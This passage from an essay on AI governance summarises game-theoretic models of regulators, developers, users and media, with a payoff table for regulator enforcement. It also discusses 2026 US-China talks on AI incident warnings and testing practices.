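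The 15 percent risk is an assumption based on surveys of AI researchers. At 5 percent, the first threshold in the top row rises from 1.6 to 2.9. The paper argues that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, and cites President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so governments' concern can also fall.

### When a regulator does its job

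Both models treat a government as a single player that can carry out whatever it decides. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) instead models the separate choices of users, developers and regulators. Users adopt AI or don't, developers build it safely or cut corners, and regulators pay to enforce the rules or save the money. Members of each group tend to copy whoever in their group is doing best. Regulators receive funding when users adopt AI, for instance through taxes on sales.

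The next table shows what a regulator gains by enforcing when everyone uses AI. As in the paper's examples, funding is 4, regulating costs 0.5 and punishing an offender costs another 0.5.

| Arrangement | If all developers cut corners | If all developers comply |
|---|---|---|
| Funding doesn't depend on enforcement | −1 | −0.5 |
| Regulators also earn 2 for catching an offender | 1 | −0.5 |
| Users adopt AI only if the regulator enforces | 3 | 3.5 |
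| The same, but regulating costs 5 | −1.5 | −1 |

In the first row, regulators never enforce, and a larger fine doesn't help because the regulator's payoff doesn't depend on it. Rewards for catching offenders produce a cycle in which enforcement makes developers comply, regulators stop because they have nobody to catch, and violations return. A similar cycle arises when inspections are costly. Enforcement lasts only in the third row, where users who care whether the regulator is working give it a reason to continue even when everyone complies. If regulation costs more than the funding it protects, even these users can't sustain enforcement. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) presents a related model in which regulators also stop acting as their costs rise.

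Users can reward good regulators only if they can tell which ones are good. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds journalists and other commentators who can investigate either developers or regulators. Accurate reports about developers let users avoid unsafe products, and regulators then stop enforcing because users no longer depend on them. Accurate reports about regulators keep enforcement going. But commentators investigate only if they gain by it. If an uninformed verdict is wrong half the time and an investigation costs 5, the reward for being right and the damage from being wrong must together exceed 10.

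These results apply less well to catastrophic risks, because most of the possible victims are not users. Voters would have to take the users' place and judge whether a regulator was preventing a disaster that had not happened yet.

Alalawi and colleagues suggest adding foreign competition to future models, with developers moving to friendlier regulatory blocs and regulators copying the blocs that seem to do better. A regulator might then enforce less to keep developers from leaving, even if its own voters wanted strict rules. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) object that existing models rely too heavily on winner-takes-all races, when several AI systems might share the market. If they did, coming first would be worth less, and governments would have a weaker excuse for not enforcing the rules.

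### What Washington and Beijing have said

Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his administration's name for AI. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, he called the technology "almost completely good" but added that "we have to watch it", VOA reports. Opposing global rules doesn't rule out domestic ones, but a developer could reasonably expect this government to avoid enforcement that might slow American companies. However, its order in June that led Anthropic to shut off two models shows that it will sometimes act quickly against a leading American developer. The order doesn't show that it will enforce a general rule consistently.

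The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said the dialogue would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*).

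In November, Bessent said that the countries are setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and that he expects them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. After the Shenzhen meeting, he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement. Rediff reports that Xinhua, China's state news agency, quoted Xi as saying more generally that the countries should ensure "AI remains under human control".

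The warning channel gives Washington a new reason to enforce domestic rules that require developers to report incidents, because it can't promptly warn China about an incident that an American developer has hidden. Shared testing methods could also help each country later judge the other's precautions.

Neither measure would show a government whether its rival is speeding up, and in RAND's model an agreement can't last unless governments can know this. An incident report covers an accident that has already happened, and a country could report every accident while racing at full speed. In the example with c = 6, each country needs to be 67 percent confident that the other will restrain, and talks without inspections may not make it that confident. If c is 3 and the countries choose only once, no amount of confidence would be enough.

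The talks could delay domestic law. A government that hopes to offer limits on its own developers in exchange for limits on China's has a reason not to impose its own limits first, especially if it thinks China would race anyway. Some lawmakers oppose such a delay. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress in November to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said this could not wait until 2027.

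A promise between two countries to block models that fail shared tests would make domestic enforcement more credible, because a government that let one of its own developers ignore a failed test would risk the other country ending its restraint. Bessent spoke of exchanging testing practices but not of blocking models that fail.
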